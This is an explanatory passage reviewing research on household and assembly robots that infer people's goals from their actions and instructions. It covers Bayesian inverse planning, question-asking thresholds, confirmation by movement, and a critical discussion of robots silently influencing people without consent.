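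The network did better than people at levels 3 and 4, but probably not because it understands people better. If the information isn't in the episode, the network must have learned from its training what this simulated person tends to want. GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since surpassed, didn't have that training. It might fetch a radish when the person was making soup. That is reasonable, but the benchmark counted it as wrong because none of its goals combined radishes with soup. A robot in a real home would have to learn its owner's preferences to have the same advantage as the network.

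### Bayes' rule with actions and words

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, treat the instruction as one more observation. They assume that the person has a plan for both partners, acts on their own part of it, and mentions some of the helper's part:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(plan | goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

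A softmax planner gives the probability of the actions. To get the probability of the words, the method picks out the steps of the plan worth mentioning, and a language model estimates how likely someone would be to request those steps using the person's sentence.

In one household problem, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The plates suggest how many places to set, and the request identifies what is missing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose four goals are equally likely, the plates favour three places over four by 0.8 to 0.2, and the words favour cutlery over bowls by 0.9 to 0.1.

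| Goal | Actions only | Words only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three places, with cutlery | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Three places, with bowls | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Four places, with cutlery | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Four places, with bowls | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Neither words nor actions alone raise any goal's probability above 0.5, but together they make one goal fairly likely. Results on 25 household problems followed the same pattern. The true goal had an average probability of 0.63 with both sources, 0.37 with words alone and 0.25 with actions alone. Completing the task took about a third longer with either source alone than with both, and 48 per cent longer when the helper took the instruction literally. The researchers had written the problems to be ambiguous, so the benefit would be smaller with everyday requests, many of which are clear.

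The helper also has to exclude its own behaviour from the evidence it uses to infer the person's goal. If it has been standing still and treats this as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person wants something that needs no help, and keep standing still.

Words are most useful early in a task. In Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, a similar model inferred which of four gems a person and a robot were trying to fetch. Before either had moved, including the instruction raised the probability the model assigned to the correct gem from 0.25 to 0.64. Halfway through, the probability was 0.65 with the instruction and 0.55 without it, and by the end the two were almost equal. The judgments of 60 people who heard the instruction and 60 who didn't followed the same pattern.

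The network Wan and colleagues used needs labelled examples, like other trained networks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method needs a list of possible goals, and they left question-asking for future work.

Sometimes a person's speech and actions both leave the same detail unclear. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) includes instructions such as "Please place the nut on the peg" for a robot with one peg on its left and another on its right. If the person's actions don't suggest which peg they mean, the robot can only guess or ask.

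### Deciding when and what to ask

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps with cooking without a fixed list of dishes, because a person at home could be making almost anything. The person says something general, such as "I want a quick Italian dinner", and starts cooking. After each step, a language model updates a list of dishes that fit both the request and the actions so far, and scores each one. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and chooses an action that suits the likely dishes.

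It asks a question if

entropy of its beliefs > *C* × log(number of plausible dishes)

where *C* is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which keeps the robot from asking several in a row. The logarithm is the highest entropy possible with that many dishes, so the robot in effect compares *C* with its uncertainty as a share of the maximum.

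With four dishes at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, that share is 0.92. If *C* starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 per step to a minimum of 0.5, the robot would ask after two steps. If one dish had a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the share would be 0.42, which is below the minimum, so the robot wouldn't ask.

To choose a question, the robot estimates how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty. With four equally likely dishes, two warm and two cold, asking "warm or chilled?" reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1. Asking whether the person wants one particular dish reduces it by only 0.81 bits on average, because the answer will usually be no. However, the method assumes for simplicity that every answer is equally likely. If the probabilities after each answer add up to one, the question about a single dish appears to remove 1.21 bits, so the robot would choose it over the more informative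 question about temperature.

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated meals averaging 22.7 steps. The simulated person was making one of 30 recipes, which the robot didn't know. In the table, a mistake is an extra step caused by the robot.

| What the robot used | Top guess right | Right dish in top three | Mistakes per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences, with a small language model | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
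| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| An earlier method based on dialogue | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| Actions and preferences, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| The same with questions, small language model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| The same with questions, larger language model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

Most of the drop in mistakes came before the robot asked anything, even though its top guess was hardly better than the other methods'. Knowing the exact dish matters less if the robot chooses steps that suit several dishes.

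With questions, the robot reportedly made its last wrong guess 6 to 7 per cent of the way through a meal. This is inconsistent with its top guess being wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, so the number of mistakes is probably the more reliable result.

### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose the right action saves the person *s* seconds, the wrong one costs them *L*, and the robot's best guess is right with probability *p*. If a question takes *q* seconds and always gets a correct answer, asking is better than guessing when

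*q* < (1 − *p*) × (*s* + *L*)

If a correct guess saves 20 seconds, a wrong one loses 30, and the guess has a 0.8 probability of being right, asking is better than acting on the guess only when the question takes less than 10 seconds. If a wrong guess loses 100 seconds, that limit rises to 24, but a question that takes more than 20 seconds is still worse than waiting.

The rule used by Ghose and colleagues leaves out *s* and *L*. A robot following this rule might ask whether the person wants red or white sauce while the water is still heating, when the answer does not affect what the robot should do next.

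The robot asked an average of 1.94 questions per meal and made 0.8 to 1.8 fewer mistakes, depending on the language model, so each question prevented roughly 0.4 to 0.9 mistakes. If each mistake delayed the person by 20 seconds, a question would have to take less than about 8 to 18 seconds to save time.

In a second test, the robot knew all 30 recipes and many ways of making each one. Although it was uncertain about the dish, it made only 0.12 mistakes per meal without asking questions. When it could ask, it made none, but it still asked 1.23 questions per meal. The questions prevented about one mistake for every ten asked, so few people would think them worth the interruption.

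The simulated person answered immediately and correctly, but real people may be talking to someone else or may not have decided yet. In three trials with members of the research group, the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step, which is long enough for most people to do the job themselves. In one trial, a person who wanted "something healthy" had vegetables that suited several dishes. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and inferred from the answer that they were making a salad. It then made one mistake, adding oil.

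### Confirming or correcting a guess by moving

A robot can also show what it has inferred by starting to act, and the person's reaction can then confirm or correct the inference. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) tried this in an assembly task in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*. A person lines up four pairs of electrical connectors in any order, and a robot arm pushes each pair together. Some pushes fail, and the robot can't tell which, so the person takes hold of the arm and guides it to the right place.

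The robot tracks intention at two levels. The upper level is whether the person wants to work alongside the robot or guide it, and the lower level is what they are reaching for. Someone working alongside the robot may reach for one of the four connectors or the spare parts area, while someone who wants to guide the robot reaches for its gripper.

Thirty times a second, the robot calculates how well the person's wrist movement fits each target. It averages these likelihoods within each way of working, weighted by how probable each target was, and uses the averages to update the upper level. It then multiplies the new probability of each way of working by the probability of each target within it.

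For example, suppose the probability is 0.9 that the person is working alongside the robot and 0.1 that they want to guide it. If they are working alongside it, the five targets are equally likely. Their hand then moves towards the gripper, which is near connector 2. Suppose the likelihood of this movement is 0.5 for the gripper, 0.4 for connector 2, and 0.05 for each of the other four targets. The average likelihood across the five targets is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12. The probability that the person wants to guide the robot rises from 0.1 to 0.32, but connector 2 is still the most likely target at 0.46.

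Applying Bayes' rule to all six targets at once would give the same answer. The levels are useful because the person can change targets without changing how they want to work, and because the robot needs the upper level to decide whether to avoid the person's hand or approach it.

If the probability of guiding stays above 0.9 for half a second, the robot moves towards the person's wrist. It then checks whether the hand is still coming towards it. If the hand heads for a connector instead, the robot goes back to work. If the person takes hold of the arm, the contact confirms that they meant to guide it.

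Ten people tried four versions of the system, six times each. The last two columns are ratings out of five.

| Version | Time | Energy used by the person | Failed connectors | Satisfaction | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pushes, no guidance | 103 s | – | 1.84 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Person guides every push | 64 s | 31.8 J | 0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Robot infers when to accept guidance | 171 s | 13.4 J | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
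| The same, with checking | 167 s | 8.9 J | 0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

People liked the full system best, although it took more than twice as long as guiding the arm by hand. It required less physical work, and the checking raised their rating of how well the robot understood their working preferences from 3.7 to 4.7. But they felt safest when they controlled every movement. One participant said of that version, "I felt relatively safe because the robot wasn't moving on its own."

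The robot with checking wrongly approached the person 0.86 times per trial on average, so people often had to correct it, but each correction took only a movement they were already making. This works when the robot's first move is easy to reverse, as with an arm moving slowly through the air, but not when the robot has already done something it can't undo, such as pouring the sauce.

### Acting so that the next move is informative

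The robot can also influence what the person does next so that their actions reveal their goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot looks for *critical decision points*, situations where different goals would lead to different next actions. To find them, it predicts the person's next action for every possible goal and adds up the disagreement between each pair of predictions.

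For the salad and the stew, the disagreement is zero while there are vegetables left to fetch, and highest when the only step left is to choose the bowl or the pan. The robot should therefore finish fetching the vegetables, which helps with either dish, and let the person choose the bowl or the pan, which shows the dish they want. If the robot put the vegetables in the pan itself, it would be guessing that the person wants stew.

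The robot plans four moves ahead and weighs how many recipes its actions would suit against how much it expects to learn. In another example, it infers that the person is making either oatmeal or a parfait. It fetches a spoon, which both need, and predicts that the person will fetch salt for the oatmeal or sugar for the parfait.

The researchers simulated 30 known recipes with an average of 18.7 steps. The robot caused 0.70 extra steps per meal, compared with 7.0 for a method that gave more weight to gaining information and 11.0 for one that inferred the goal without trying to influence the person. On average, the robot made its last wrong guess about halfway through. It did worse when the researchers removed either part of its calculation, so an informative action also needs to be useful.

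The rules of the simulation made people easier to influence. The two partners took turns and could not wait or repeat a step, so once the robot had used up the shared steps, the person had to take one that revealed the dish. At home, the person could do something else instead, such as check their phone. The physical robot worked with only one person, a member of the research team, on two recipes.

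The same approach worked against an opponent. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot let the other player see it so that they would run towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way they went. In a room-sized version with a researcher controlling the other player, the robot caught them in 27 steps on average. Two simpler strategies took 24 and 39 steps longer.

### Influencing people without their agreement

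A robot that arranges a kitchen to find out what the cook wants does so without the cook's consent, unlike in hide-and-seek, where the players have agreed to compete. Ghose and colleagues discuss technical limitations, such as turn-taking and the need for a list of goals, but not consent.

Fetching a spoon that the person needs anyway seems harmless. It changes what is left to do, but so does all help. A prompting action is harder to justify when the robot chooses it over a more useful one, because the person then gets less help so that the robot can learn something they didn't offer to tell it. Prompting can also force a decision too early. Someone who hasn't chosen between salad and stew may prefer to keep chopping while they think.

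The robot's actions can also distort its evidence about what a person wants. If the robot leaves the bowl closer to the person than the pan, they may make a salad because it is easier. The robot will then count this as evidence that they wanted salad all along.

Asking a question avoids most of these problems, since the person knows what the robot is trying to learn and can decline to answer. Asking may also work better. In the 2025 tests by Ghose and colleagues, a robot that knew the 30 recipes made no mistakes when it could use speech and ask questions, compared with the 0.70 extra steps for the robot that influenced people silently. This comparison is rough because the simulations differed. Silent influence is easier to justify when the person can't speak or is busy with a conversation. Even then, the robot could choose only between equally helpful actions and let its owner switch this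 behaviour off.

### People who act to be understood

People who want help may make their goals clear without influence from the helper. In Kumar and Steyvers (2023), *Help me help you*, 80 pairs of people played an online game in which they moved coloured blocks between rooms. One player had one of 48 secret goals, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The other player could move a block or pass, and the two couldn't talk.

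Two first moves could be equally useful but rule out different numbers of goals. In one example, moving a blue block straight to room C was consistent with six possible goals, while moving a green block off a blue one was consistent with 12. When players made a useful first move, it ruled out more goals than a randomly chosen useful move would have. Their partners passed on more than 40 per cent of their first turns, probably to wait for more evidence.

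This changes what an observer can infer from an action. Suppose a stew always starts with an onion, while a salad can start with either an onion or the salad bowl. If someone making a salad would choose between them at random, seeing the person fetch the onion lowers the probability of salad from 0.5 to 0.33. But if they want to be understood and would fetch the bowl nine times out of ten, seeing them fetch the onion lowers it to 0.09. Not fetching the bowl is now much stronger evidence against salad, just as it mattered earlier that the speaker didn't ask for the coat.

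A robot that misjudges whether a person means their actions to communicate something will miss the signal or be overconfident. Inverse planning usually assumes that people act only to reach their goals, so it treats an action meant to make the goal clear as merely efficient, or as a mistake if it involves a detour. The opposite error is to treat every action as a signal. For example, if someone fetches the onion first because it was nearest, the robot may wrongly conclude that they were signalling a plan to make salad.

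People's signals may also change as they get used to the robot. Someone who knows that it fetches whatever they look at may stare at the salt to ask for it, or avoid looking at the biscuits. A model trained on people who didn't know that a robot was watching would misread both.
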